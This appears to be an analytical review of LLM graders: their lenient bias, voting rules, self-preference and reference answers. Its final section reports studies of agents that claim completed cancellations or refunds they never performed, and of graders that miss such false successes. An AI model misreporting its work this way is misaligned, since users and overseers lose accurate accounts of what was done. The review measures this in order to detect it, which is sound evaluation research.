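Human experts labelled the comments of six writers. The labels for GPT-4's comments came from an earlier dataset, and labelling the other five writers' comments took about 200 hours.

| Writer | Comments | Invalid | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
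| GPT-4 | 911 | 123 | 86.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 873 | 40 | 95.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,230 | 88 | 92.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1,019 | 66 | 93.5% |
| Qwen Coder Plus | 894 | 64 | 92.8% |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 1,046 | 72 | 93.1% |

In total, 453 of the 5,973 comments were invalid, or 7.6%.

### Why agreement hid the problem

Most graders had a TPR above 96% and a TNR below 25%. They agreed with the human labels most of the time because only about one comment in 13 was invalid. The table compares a typical grader with one that passes everything and with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest TNR of the 14 graders. The last two columns are calculated from the two rates and the numbers of valid and invalid comments.

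| Grader | TPR | TNR | Agreement | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 100% | 0% | 92.4% | 50.0% |
| Typical grader | 96% | 25% | 90.6% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 81.5% | 68.7% |

Agreement ranks the useless grader first and the most discerning one last, while balanced accuracy reverses the order.

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught more than half of the invalid comments, but it had the lowest TPR of all the graders. It wrongly failed about 890 valid comments and correctly failed about 240 invalid ones, so roughly four out of five of the comments it failed were valid.

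It wouldn't have given the most accurate pass rate either. The six writers' true success rate was 92.4% overall. At these error rates, the typical grader would produce a pass rate of 94.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 81%. The typical grader is lenient, but it comes closer because its false passes and false fails nearly cancel out when almost every comment is good. For a writer that is right only half the time, the typical grader would produce a pass rate of 85.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65%.

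Jain and colleagues write that the graders consistently overestimated the writers, but the largest error by any single grader was an underestimate. The strictest grader gave Qwen Coder Plus a pass rate of 75.2%, which was 17.6 points below its true rate of 92.8%, and the most lenient gave it 97.6%, which was 4.8 points too high.

### Five objections out of fourteen

Under a simple majority, a comment passes if at least eight of the 14 graders pass it. Jain and colleagues also tried a veto, under which a comment fails if at least four graders fail it. A comment that nine graders pass and five fail would therefore pass under the majority rule but fail under the veto.

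When graders rarely object, five objections are fairly strong evidence that something is wrong, so a veto makes sense. The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid comments, compared with 19.2% for majority vote, and still passed 95.5% of the valid ones.

Jain and colleagues chose a threshold of four because it gave the smallest error against the human labels. They measured that error on the same six writers they used to choose the threshold, so it is probably a little lower than it would be on new ones. The votes alone don't show that the threshold should be four. All 14 graders correctly accepted only 58% of the valid comments, so a veto by any single grader could reject up to 42% of them. It would also miss the invalid comments that no grader caught, which made up 26% or 29% of the total (the paper gives both figures).

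Other tasks need different voting thresholds. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* tested a rule that rejected a mathematics solution if any of 16 votes rejected it. The rule caught 82.9% of flawed solutions in one group of tests, but in most of the other tests it rejected more sound solutions than the experiment allowed.

*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a panel of three graders checking claims against evidence. When one grader's vote was enough to mark the evidence as conflicting, the panel identified 89.3% of the conflicting cases, but its accuracy on claims that the evidence clearly supported or refuted was 67.0%, compared with 78.0% for the baseline. In 14 of 27 conflicting cases that the panel got wrong by majority vote, all three graders had voted for the same wrong verdict, so a veto would not have helped.

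### Missing verdicts

About 9.7% of the verdicts in *Beyond Consensus* were missing or unusable. Each grader judged all the comments on a program in one reply and had to repeat each comment with its line number. A verdict could get lost if the grader reworded the comment, wrote "line 3" instead of "3", or made up a label such as "partially valid".

A missing verdict has the same effect as a fail under the majority rule, which always requires eight passes, and the same effect as a pass under the veto, which requires four fails.

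| Pass votes | Fail votes | Missing | Majority | Veto by four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 0 | Pass | Fail |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | Fail | Pass |
| 11 | 3 | 0 | Pass | Pass |

On the original data, the majority's pass rate was off by up to 14.8 points. The largest error must have come from failing too many valid comments, because even passing every comment would overrate GPT-4, the weakest writer, by only 13.5 points.

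Jain and colleagues then repaired the data by standardising the labels, matching reworded comments to the originals and using the first line where a grader or writer had given a range of lines. The repair reduced the missing verdicts to 3.5% and the majority's maximum error to 4.8 points. The veto's maximum error was 4.4 points before the repair, according to an appendix, and 2.8 points after it. Most of the majority's apparent disadvantage therefore came from how it counted missing verdicts.

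The missing verdicts were probably concentrated on particular comments. If they were spread evenly, each comment would lack only one or two of its 14 votes, which would rarely stop a good comment from getting eight passes. Missing verdicts may also explain the 17.6-point error for Qwen Coder Plus, because the paper calculates each grader's pass rate as a share of all comments, including those without a verdict.

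Formatting faults like these have little to do with whether a comment is valid, but votes can also be missing for reasons that depend on the answer. In *UDHRBench* (2026), four models checked chatbot answers for human rights violations, and one model's safety filter (Fanar's) blocked judgments of violations more often than judgments of acceptable answers. A veto would be a poor choice there, because the missing votes are the ones most likely to have been objections.

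### Small errors with most failures still missed

A maximum error of 2.8 points sounds as if the veto had nearly solved the problem, but it still passed 69% of the invalid comments. Its pass rates were close to the truth because its two kinds of error cancel for a writer that is right about 94% of the time, and five of the six writers were between 92.8% and 95.4%. With the same TPR and TNR, the veto would do much worse on weaker writers:

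| True success rate | Pass rate under the veto |
|---|---|
| 95% | 94.2% |
| 93% | 93.7% |
| 70% | 87.6% |
| 50% | 82.3% |

The narrow range also makes accurate guesses easy. A guess of 91% for every writer, made without reading any comments, would be off by at most 4.5 points. Choosing 91% takes some hindsight, but the guess beats the repaired majority vote of 14 models.

### Estimating writers and graders together

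Jain and colleagues' other method estimates the graders' errors and corrects for them. It uses the formula for the observed pass rate to calculate the share of a writer's comments that a grader passes from the writer's success rate and the grader's TPR and TNR. With 14 writers and 14 graders, there are 196 observed shares and 42 unknowns (14 success rates, 14 TPRs and 14 TNRs). A regression finds the 42 values that bring the calculated shares closest to the observed ones.

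Even with this much data, the shares of comments passed can't determine the true success rates on their own. Suppose a grader passes 95% of one writer's comments and 93% of another's. If the grader is perfect, those are the true success rates. If it passes 99% of good comments (a TPR of 0.99) but rejects only 21% of bad ones (a TNR of 0.21), the true rates are 80% and 70%. Adding graders doesn't resolve this, because each has its own unknown TPR and TNR. Without human labels, the regression's maximum error was 15.8 points.

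Human labels for some of the writers provide the missing information. The regression then penalizes estimates that differ from those writers' true success rates or from the TPRs and TNRs measured against human labels. Jain and colleagues got the best results by weighting the TNR penalty ten times as heavily as the TPR penalty. The regression roughly matched the best voting rule with one labelled writer, and with five, its maximum error on the remaining writer was 1.2 points.

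That last figure is an average. When five of six writers are labelled, only one is left to test, so its error is automatically the maximum. Jain and colleagues repeated the test with each writer left out in turn and averaged the six results. Predicting each writer's success rate as the mean of the other five, without graders, gives an average error of 2.3 points, which the regression roughly halves. The regression also did better on the hard case, GPT-4, where the simple mean was off by 7.0 points. The regression's worst result was better than the best voting rule's.

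Using five writers for the regression requires about 5,000 labelled comments, though the project's web page, AICET's *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, describes the requirement as "just a handful of human-annotated datasets". A team could instead label 300 random comments from the new writer, which would take about 12 hours at the same labelling speed. For a writer that is right 93% of the time, the average error would also be about 1.2 points. The regression would save work only for a team that expected to test more than about 17 new models.

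### One error rate for every writer

The regression assumes that a grader's TPR and TNR are the same for every writer. Jain and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and it doesn't seem to quite hold in their data. If the veto's TPR of 95.5% and TNR of 30.9% applied equally to all six writers, the veto would give GPT-4 a pass rate of 91.9%, which is 5.4 points too high. But its largest error on any writer was 2.8 points. If these figures come from the same version of the data, the veto must have failed more of GPT-4's comments than its overall rates predict.

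The dataset is too small to test the assumption properly. Claude 3 Opus wrote only 40 invalid comments, so if a grader caught 10 of them, its actual TNR on that model's comments could be from about 14% to 40%.

The assumption can fail badly elsewhere. On the biology questions where grading reversed the order of two models, Fiedler found that Mistral Large had a Youden's J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Gemma was the better model, but a simpler correction that used the same error rates for both models widened its apparent deficit from 12.7 points to 33.0.

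Human writers may differ from models even more. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), graders judged only 88% of human comments on student essays to be accurate and helpful. The researchers read the 448 rejected comments and found that some were useless, but graders had often penalised kinds of feedback that models rarely write, such as friendly personal praise and terse corrections ("comma after to"). Error rates measured only on models' comments would make teachers look worse than they are.

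### Does the bias appear elsewhere?

Sampling error doesn't explain the low TNR in *Beyond Consensus*, because with 453 invalid comments, a TNR of 25% is uncertain by only about four points either way. But every grader used the same prompt, which describes the comments as a teaching assistant's and includes a worked example in which a comment is passed. Either could encourage graders to pass comments, and the paper doesn't test other wordings.

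The human labels may contain errors too. *Beyond Consensus* gives no figure for agreement between its experts. In *Evaluating Language Models for Generating and Judging Programming Feedback* (2024), two expert programmers labelled 456 pieces of similar feedback and reached a kappa of only 0.54 before discussing their differences. If experts wrongly marked 2% of valid comments as invalid, about 110 of the 453 "invalid" comments would actually be valid, and a perfect grader would have a measured TNR of about 0.75. Errors at that rate wouldn't explain a TNR below 0.25, but they might explain many of the "invalid" comments that no grader failed.

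Newer studies have found the same bias in other tasks. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 graders on 1,019 runs by agents operating websites, phones and desktop computers. The graders passed unsuccessful runs far more often than they failed successful ones. Since 57% of the runs were unsuccessful, the bias isn't limited to data with few bad answers. In *UDHRBench*, three of the four graders (all but ChatGPT) missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable answers.

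*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) reports the strongest contrary result. Six current models judged whether short Python and Java programs met their written requirements, and they passed only about 1% of the buggy ones. When asked for a verdict alone, they failed 10.6% of the programs labeled correct, but many of those had real defects, and correcting the labels lowered the figure to 3.7%. The models therefore had a TPR of about 0.96 and a TNR of about 0.99. The graders in *Beyond Consensus* had a similar TPR but a TNR of only 0.25.

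The models are newer, but the task is probably easier too. To grade a short program, a model only has to decide whether it meets its requirement, and one failing input proves that it doesn't. A comment on a student's code can be wrong even when the code is faulty, so the grader must also check whether the comment describes the bug correctly. Rerunning *Beyond Consensus* with current models would show how much of the difference comes from the task, but nobody seems to have done this.

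Whether a grader's errors are mostly false passes or false fails also depends on the model and the prompt. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, graders with a reference answer were right 96.5% of the time on average. Switching models changed the share of errors that were false passes by up to 56.1 percentage points, and a detailed prompt lowered it by 28.9 points. A team therefore can't assume that its grader is lenient just because other graders were.

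A grading system can also pass bad work for reasons unrelated to the model's judgment. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's food-ordering agent. In 100 conversations, its automatic check flagged no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the grader noted a suspected bug in 125. The final pass-or-fail decision didn't use the grader's notes or scores, so a more capable grader would not have changed it.

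Researchers still use graders of this kind without checking them. In *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026), GPT-4.1, one of the 14 graders in *Beyond Consensus*, rated 409 of 442 programming hints as helpful (92.5%). The researchers took this as support for using such hints safely in classrooms. If GPT-4.1 had a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25 on these hints, only about 83% of them were good, and about 14 of every 100 hints that passed were bad.

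## Self-preference and the effects of wording and length on verdicts

A lenient grader can still rank agents correctly if it is equally lenient with all of them. In FAIL-TaLMs, GPT-4o may not be equally lenient, because it is both the grader and one of the agents. It leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet by one to five points in the three main settings.

A grader shows self-preference if it is more likely to pass a wrong answer when the answer comes from its own model or model family. Its TNR is then lower on answers from that model or family. If GPT-4o gets more passes only because it solves more tasks, that isn't self-preference.

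Suppose GPT-4o and Claude both truly succeed on 60% of tasks, and the grader passes 90% of each agent's successes. If it also passes 30% of GPT-4o's failures but only 20% of Claude's, their pass rates are 66% and 62%. On harder tasks, where both succeed 20% of the time, the pass rates are 42% and 34%. The same bias creates a gap of 8 points instead of 4 because the agents fail twice as often.

Treviño and colleagues also gave the agents the fully specified requests without any tools. The grader passed 29% of GPT-4o's answers and 10% of Claude's, by far the widest gap between the two. With no tool outputs to check against, the grader can judge little besides whether an answer sounds plausible, so self-preference could have a large effect. But Claude may have declined to answer more often. In the tests where a necessary tool was missing, Claude recognised the problem 70% of the time and GPT-4o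 6%. The pass rates can't show which explanation is right.

### When a model is right to favour its own answers

To separate bias from quality, researchers need tasks with answers that a program can check. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used competition mathematics (MATH500), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and short programming tasks (MBPP+). Eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families answered the questions. Each then compared its own answers with those of seven other models, including GPT-4o, without being told which model had written which answer. The important cases are the disputed pairs, in which exactly one answer is correct.

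Stronger models chose their own answers more often, and they were also better at picking the correct one. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in a disputed pair on the mathematics problems, it was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose that answer 86% of the time on the mathematics problems and 73% of the time on the knowledge questions.

Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models favour themselves mostly for good reason. The 96.6% is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Together with the 86%, it implies that Qwen's answer was correct in roughly 96% of the disputed pairs, so Qwen would have been right about as often if it had always chosen its own answer without reading either.

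The 86% also doesn't show that Qwen chose those answers because they were its own. A model that gets 41 for a problem whose answer is 42 will probably favour any solution that ends in 41, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tests this explanation by measuring the grader's choices in judgments that don't include its own answer. In reproductions of four well-known studies, the grader's uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Half of the reported effects lost statistical significance, and 44% of the experiments should have shown no bias or a negative one. Some self-preference remained, but much less than the original studies suggested.

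Chen and colleagues also found that graders chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict. Models trained to reason at length did best, but they were different models from the rest, so some of the improvement may come from greater skill at the tasks. FAIL-TaLMs requires GPT-4o to begin its reply with the verdict, which is the least favourable arrangement.

All of these experiments by Chen and colleagues compare two answers. They don't show how far the results apply to single pass-or-fail verdicts, or to models from the same family as the grader.

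### Questions the grader can't answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match to FAIL-TaLMs for single verdicts. Its graders include GPT-4o and are allowed to reason before voting, and each verdict is the majority of five votes.

Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, such as how a two-year telephone lease should appear in a company's accounts. Krumdick and colleagues added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from the MT-Bench benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each answer, failing it if any part was wrong. Of these answers, 1,036 had a clear human verdict. The table shows the agreement (Cohen's kappa) between each grader and the human markers, separately for questions the grader itself had answered correctly and those it had not.

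| Grader | Could answer, no reference | Could answer, with reference | Couldn't answer, no reference | Couldn't answer, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

GPT-4o agreed with human graders only slightly more than chance would produce (0.16, plus or minus 0.14) on questions it had itself answered incorrectly. Its agreement on the same answers was 0.81 when it had a correct reference answer, so the low figure reflects its inability to work out the correct answers itself, not any special difficulty in grading them.

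Krumdick and colleagues also found that graders passed wrong answers more often, on average, when they had written the answers themselves. Self-preference could explain this, but part of the pattern would appear without it, because a grader has a better chance of noticing a mistake on a question it can solve. When GPT-4o grades its own wrong answers, it has already failed all of those questions, but it can solve some of the questions that other models got wrong.

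The effect could be large. Suppose GPT-4o passes 50% of wrong answers on tasks it can't solve and 10% on tasks it can, regardless of who wrote them. It then passes 50% of its own wrong answers. If it can't solve 60% of the tasks that Claude fails, it passes 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10%, or 34%, of Claude's wrong answers. If both agents truly succeed on 60% of tasks, GPT-4o's measured pass rate is 6.4 points higher than Claude's, even without favouritism.

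To isolate favouritism, researchers would have to compare how a grader marks its own wrong answers with how it marks other models' wrong answers to the same questions. Krumdick and colleagues' error rates combine all the questions, so they don't isolate favouritism.

The problem is probably smaller for agents when the grader can see the tool outputs. It can then check an answer about train times from Ghent, for example, against the timetable instead of relying on recall. The finance results apply more directly to the no-tools run of FAIL-TaLMs and to any grader that sees only the final answer.

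### What a reference answer fixes

A correct reference helped every grader in the table, and it helped most where the grader couldn't answer the question. Across all the questions, the small Qwen 2.5 7B with a reference agreed more closely with human markers (kappa 0.63) than GPT-4o did without one (0.47). This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of references, because the human markers used the same references and were told to treat them as correct.

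Asking the grader to write its own reference first is cheaper, but it doesn't help on the questions the grader gets wrong, where help is most needed. GPT-4o's kappa on those questions was 0.13 with its own answer as the reference, no better than with no reference. Krumdick and colleagues also warn that graders then favor their own answers even more.

A faulty reference is worse still. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, they compared several kinds of reference across all five graders:

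| Reference | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Written by experts | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and checked by people | 0.61 |
| Taken from an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Expert answer edited to contain a mistake | 0.21 |

An unrelated reference did no harm, but one with a mistake led graders to fail correct answers. Of the 40 references GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions, 15 were wrong or used invalid reasoning. The experts needed about an hour to write and verify each finance question and its answer, so it makes sense to have a model draft the references and people check them. References made this way gave nearly the same agreement as expert-written ones.

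The choice of grader matters much less when the grader has a good reference answer. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) had 54 models score 1,994 answers as wrong, partly right or right against a known correct answer. Half of the models agreed with the human experts about as closely as the experts agreed with each other, or more closely. One of these models, Mistral NeMo, has only 12 billion parameters.

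References also seem to reduce self-preference. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found no significant sign of it when graders had reference answers, and models that had got a question wrong could still grade answers to it accurately. In Han and colleagues' test, the grader with the highest agreement with people, Mixtral 8x22B, had written some of the answers. If it had strongly favoured its own work, that agreement should have been lower. But Krumdick and colleagues' graders passed their own wrong answers somewhat more often, even with an expert's reference, so references probably don't remove the bias completely.

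Graders tend to be generous when they have no reference answer. Kranti and Vajjala (2026) examined this in three languages in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 models rate single answers to 5,000 prompts, and the ratings bunched near the top of the scale. The paper attributes this to most answers looking good when a grader sees them alone. A pass-or-fail grader also sees each answer alone, so the same effect may contribute to the high rates of false passes in other studies, although ratings and pass-or-fail verdicts are different measures.

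Reference answers are harder to use for grading agents because many requests have more than one good answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that references helped greatly when there was a single correct answer. In a test with 500 pairs, graders reached a balanced accuracy of 0.919 with the reference answer, 0.852 with relevant background knowledge instead, and 0.645 with neither. Part of the reference answer's advantage is mechanical, because a correct answer largely repeats it.

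When graders checked 310 summaries for errors, a reference summary had the opposite effect and led them to flag more correct sentences as errors. The increase was small, and its statistical significance depended on how the errors were scored. In the train example, a reference that names only the 08:54 could lead a grader to fail an agent that recommended the earlier train. A list of requirements (arrives before 10:00, reports disruptions only if the tool returned data) would allow either train.

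### Length, tone and prompt wording

Text irrelevant to an answer's correctness can influence a grader's verdict. But most of the evidence comes from comparisons of two answers, and it's unclear how much of it applies to pass rates.

One of the oldest findings about language-model graders is that they tend to favour the longer answer in comparisons. *TrustJudge* (2025) uses a comparison prompt that tells the grader not to let length influence its decision, but this doesn't show that the instruction works. A pass-or-fail grader sees only one answer, so length would have to affect its verdict in a different way. A long answer might pass more often because it looks more thorough, or fail more often because it contains more claims that the grader can fault. Comparing raw pass rates for long and short answers wouldn't settle this, because the answers may also differ in quality, so an experiment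 would need to vary length while holding the content fixed.

The evidence on tone has a similar gap. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists a bias towards positive or negative emotional language among the known biases of graders. It also cites a set of tests for six biases that found signs of bias in about 40% of comparisons. For agents, a confident tone is more worrying than an emotional one. The train answer, for example, states flatly that there are no disruptions. Krumdick and colleagues warned their human markers to expect "confident wrong answers" from models, but they didn't measure whether a hedged version of the same mistake would fail more often.

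Researchers seem to have studied the effect of politeness on pass-or-fail verdicts even less. An apology can affect a verdict through the grading rules as well as through its tone, as with StableToolBench's trained grader.

Comparison with human labels doesn't always expose these biases. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, elaborate formatting sways human graders as well as models. If both give too much credit to a well-formatted answer, the agreement rate will look good despite the bias.

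Of the influences covered in this section, only prompt wording has direct evidence from single verdicts. Krumdick and colleagues repeated their pass-or-fail experiment with a second prompt that reworded the same instructions, and the results hardly changed. Peng and colleagues tested a stricter instruction, which helped some graders and hurt another. Rephrasing the criteria seems fairly safe, but changing them can have a large effect that differs between graders.

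The order of answers matters mainly in comparisons, where some graders favour an answer because it comes first or second. Chen and colleagues therefore ran each comparison in both orders, as did Krumdick and colleagues. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) avoids the problem by scoring each answer in its own prompt, as pass-rate grading normally does. Order can still have a smaller effect when the prompt contains a reference, since either the reference or the answer has to come first. Han and colleagues score the answer in both orders and average the two scores.

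### Answers that ask the user for more information

Model graders and people sometimes disagree about what should count as finishing a task. In *ToolPlanner*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared their agent of the same name with GPT-4 on ToolBench tasks. GPT-4 sometimes failed to use a tool successfully and ended by asking the user for more parameters. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model grader may accept such an answer where a person may not, but they didn't count how often this happened.

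ChatGPT compared each agent's answers with ToolBench's own solutions on 100 detailed requests. It preferred ToolPlanner's answer 75% of the time and GPT-4's 54% or 63% of the time, depending on whether GPT-4 could backtrack. Two crowd workers then compared the two agents' answers with each other. They favoured ToolPlanner in 41% of cases and GPT-4 in 8.5%. In another 38% they judged that both agents had completed the task, and in 12.5% that neither had.

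If "favoured" means that only that agent completed the task, the workers credited ToolPlanner with 79% of tasks and GPT-4 with 46.5%. The pass rates in the same paper are close to these figures, at 78% for ToolPlanner and 41% or 45% for GPT-4. ChatGPT therefore gave GPT-4 extra credit in its comparisons, but there is no clear sign of this in the pass rates. Wu and colleagues' observation is a reason to check how a pass-or-fail grader treats clarifying questions, but it doesn't show that such a grader accepts them.

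In FAIL-TaLMs, GPT-4o's five-point lead over Claude on requests with a missing detail could come entirely from how the grader treats answers that ask for the detail, without any self-preference. Claude recognised that a detail was missing in 42% of these requests and GPT-4o in 18%, so Claude probably had more reason to ask for it or decline. If the grader fails answers that ask, as its instructions suggest, Claude loses more points than GPT-4o.

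### More votes, or a grader from another family

Taking more votes from GPT-4o doesn't remove any of these biases, because they stay the same from vote to vote. For example, GPT-4o's kappa on questions it couldn't answer was 0.16 even with a five-vote majority. Repeating the vote doesn't remove order effects either, unless the votes alternate between the two orders.

A panel of different models reduces the effect of self-preference. Suppose three graders each pass 30% of wrong answers, except that one passes 50% of those from its own family, and their errors are independent. A majority vote then passes 21.6% of other models' wrong answers and 30% of that family's. The gap falls from 20 points for the biased grader alone to about 8 for the panel. If the graders were GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, then GPT-4o and Claude as agents would each have one grader from their own family. This is fairer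 to those two but puts Qwen and Llama, which would have none, at a disadvantage.

A diverse panel does not remove biases that all its graders share. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) argues that graders often agree because they rely on the same surface features, such as formatting.

Using a single grader from a third family, such as Gemini, would be a simpler way to compare GPT-4o with Claude. Neither agent would then grade its own answers, and the tasks an agent fails would no longer exactly match the tasks its grader can't solve. In the earlier example, if Gemini can't solve 60% of the tasks that each agent fails, it passes 34% of each agent's wrong answers. Both scores are still too high, but neither agent gains an advantage.

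Some evidence suggests that the choice of grader family often matters little. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, recalculated each model's failure rate using each grader alone and two versions of a panel. The comparisons between models stayed stable except when Gemini 3.1 Pro, the grader that agreed least with people, was used alone. However, results could be stable even if all the graders shared a bias, and judging whether a reply is safe for a child is a different task from checking an agent's work.

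A grader from a different model family may still be biased. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier findings that graders favour models that behave like them, and that preference for the same family persists when graders work from a list of criteria. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites other work that links the preference to how familiar a text is to the grader. If Gemini's typical answers resemble GPT-4o's more than Claude's, some of the advantage could remain.

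Only with human labels on both agents' answers can we measure how much more often the grader passes one agent's failures than the other's. If it passes 30% of one agent's failures and 20% of the other's, it takes about 150 failures from each agent for the difference to reach twice its standard error. Where agents fail a third of their tasks, people would have to label about 450 answers per agent to find that many failures, far more than they labeled for FAIL-TaLMs.

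## Agents that report success they did not achieve

A customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a booking. The agent replies that it has done so and that a refund is on its way, but it never called the cancellation tool, and the booking is still in the database. A grader that reads only the reply can't tell this from a real cancellation.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* calls it false success when an agent claims to have completed a task but a check of the stored data shows that it didn't. The agent's error becomes a false pass only if the grader accepts the claim.

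### How often it happens

The study uses two benchmarks that score agents with programs. τ²-bench simulates customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a phone company. The study covers 9,876 published runs by agents built on eight recent models, and 1,730 of those runs failed. AppWorld gives coding agents errands in simulated personal apps, such as those for email, payments and music.

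For τ²-bench, the study searched the agent's closing message for phrases such as "successfully", "has been" and "all set". A failed run counted as a false success if the message had one of these phrases and no admission of failure, such as "I cannot" or a transfer to a human. This method matched human labels on 91.5% of a sample of 200 runs. AppWorld needs no such search, because the agent writes "success" or "fail" into a database when it finishes.

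| Setting | Failed runs | False success | Admitted failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| τ²-bench, retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| AppWorld | 1,879 | 76% | 24% | – |

In the airline and retail settings, about one in ten of all runs, including successful ones, was a false success. The telecom rate may be low because the simulated customer can check the result independently, but telecom is the only setting where this is possible, and it had just 15 cases. On τ²-bench, false successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. In its reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to argue that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

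The AppWorld figure covers only two of the four agent designs, because the other two wrote "success" every time they finished. The two it covers reported success 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those reports (71%) were false. All 454 of their failure reports were true. The figure also comes from older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

The τ²-bench labels are less exact than the definition. An agent that issued a refund, but to the wrong card, would also be labeled a false success if it wrote that the refund "has been" issued. The benchmark's official scoring also contains errors, so some runs scored as failures may have been correct.

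### Why the graders missed it

Five models graded a sample of roughly 95 false successes and 105 real ones, giving a verdict and a confidence for each run. The table shows each grader's AUROC, which is the chance that it rated a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.50 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Grader | Full trace | Without closing message | Without any agent messages | Full trace and task specification |
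|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.55 | – |

With a sample this small, differences of a few hundredths could easily be noise. But every score is low, and telling graders to work through a checklist or go turn by turn didn't help.

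The study's explanation is that graders treat confident language as evidence of completion. It compared pairs of failed runs in which one agent claimed success and the other admitted failure. In 70% to 82% of pairs, graders rated the admitted failure as more likely to have failed. This held even when they couldn't see the closing message, so its wording can't be the whole explanation.

The prompts may have contributed, because they asked whether the agent had completed the user's task, and the published versions don't include the company's rules. A grader therefore had little reason to fail an agent for granting a forbidden refund. Giving graders the task specification, which lists the expected actions, should have fixed this, but Claude still scored only 0.63 with it.

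The study also reports that graders scored at most 0.54 on AppWorld, but that result doesn't show how well they detect failure. All 200 runs in the test had failed, and the score measures whether graders separated runs that falsely claimed success from runs that admitted failure. A perfect grader would mark all 200 as failed and so score about 0.50.

### A classifier that counts words

As an alternative, the study trained a simple text classifier that counts words and word pairs and learns from labelled runs which of them are associated with false success. On tasks it hadn't seen in training, it scored 0.83, compared with 0.64 for the best grader, and it takes about a millisecond per run instead of four seconds.

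The study's main practical claim is that the classifier finds far more false successes than the best grader for the same review effort. If people review the 10% of runs that look most suspicious, the classifier finds 72% of false successes and the best grader finds 13%. But 50% of the runs the classifier flagged were false successes, compared with 58% of those the grader flagged. If both had flagged the same number of runs from the same sample, the grader would have found more false successes.

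The figures are consistent only if the samples differed, with false successes making up about 7% of the classifier's sample and 45% of the grader's. When 45% of runs are false successes, reviewing 10% of runs can find at most 22% of the false successes, even with a perfect grader. If both methods were used to choose 10% of runs for review from a common sample with 7% false successes, and scores were bell-shaped, a method with an AUROC of 0.83 would typically find about 46% of the false successes and one with an AUROC of 0.64 about 20%, which is a bit more than twice as many rather than five times as many.

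The classifier's main advantage is that it learned from labelled runs of the same benchmark, but some of what it can learn from them is unrelated to whether an action took place. Telecom conversations supplied 44% of the real successes but only 2% of the false ones, so a program that recognised only the telecom setting would score 0.71. Classifiers trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, averaged only 0.66 to 0.70. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting raised the best of them to 0.83. A team with labels from its own service could use such a classifier to choose runs for review, but it isn't a general detector of false success.

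### Checking the application itself

A program that inspects the result doesn't depend on the agent's account. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides such checks for 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications. Each task has about seven checks, which read saved files, browser databases and the applications' own interfaces. An agent passes a task only if all of its checks pass.

After people judged 120 finished runs, Wei and colleagues scored the same runs with the coded checks and with a language-model grader, using the same checklist for both. The coded checks matched the human verdict on 113 runs, and the grader matched it on 95. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, even if the two methods never erred on the same run. Agreement on single checklist items was much closer, at 97.3% for the coded checks and 92.2% for the grader, but one wrong item can change the verdict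 on a whole task.

The grader was given the agent's reasoning, its actions and selected screenshots, and a serious mistake can look tiny in a screenshot. If an agent types two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, for example, the screenshot looks nearly right, but a program that reads the cells finds the error immediately.

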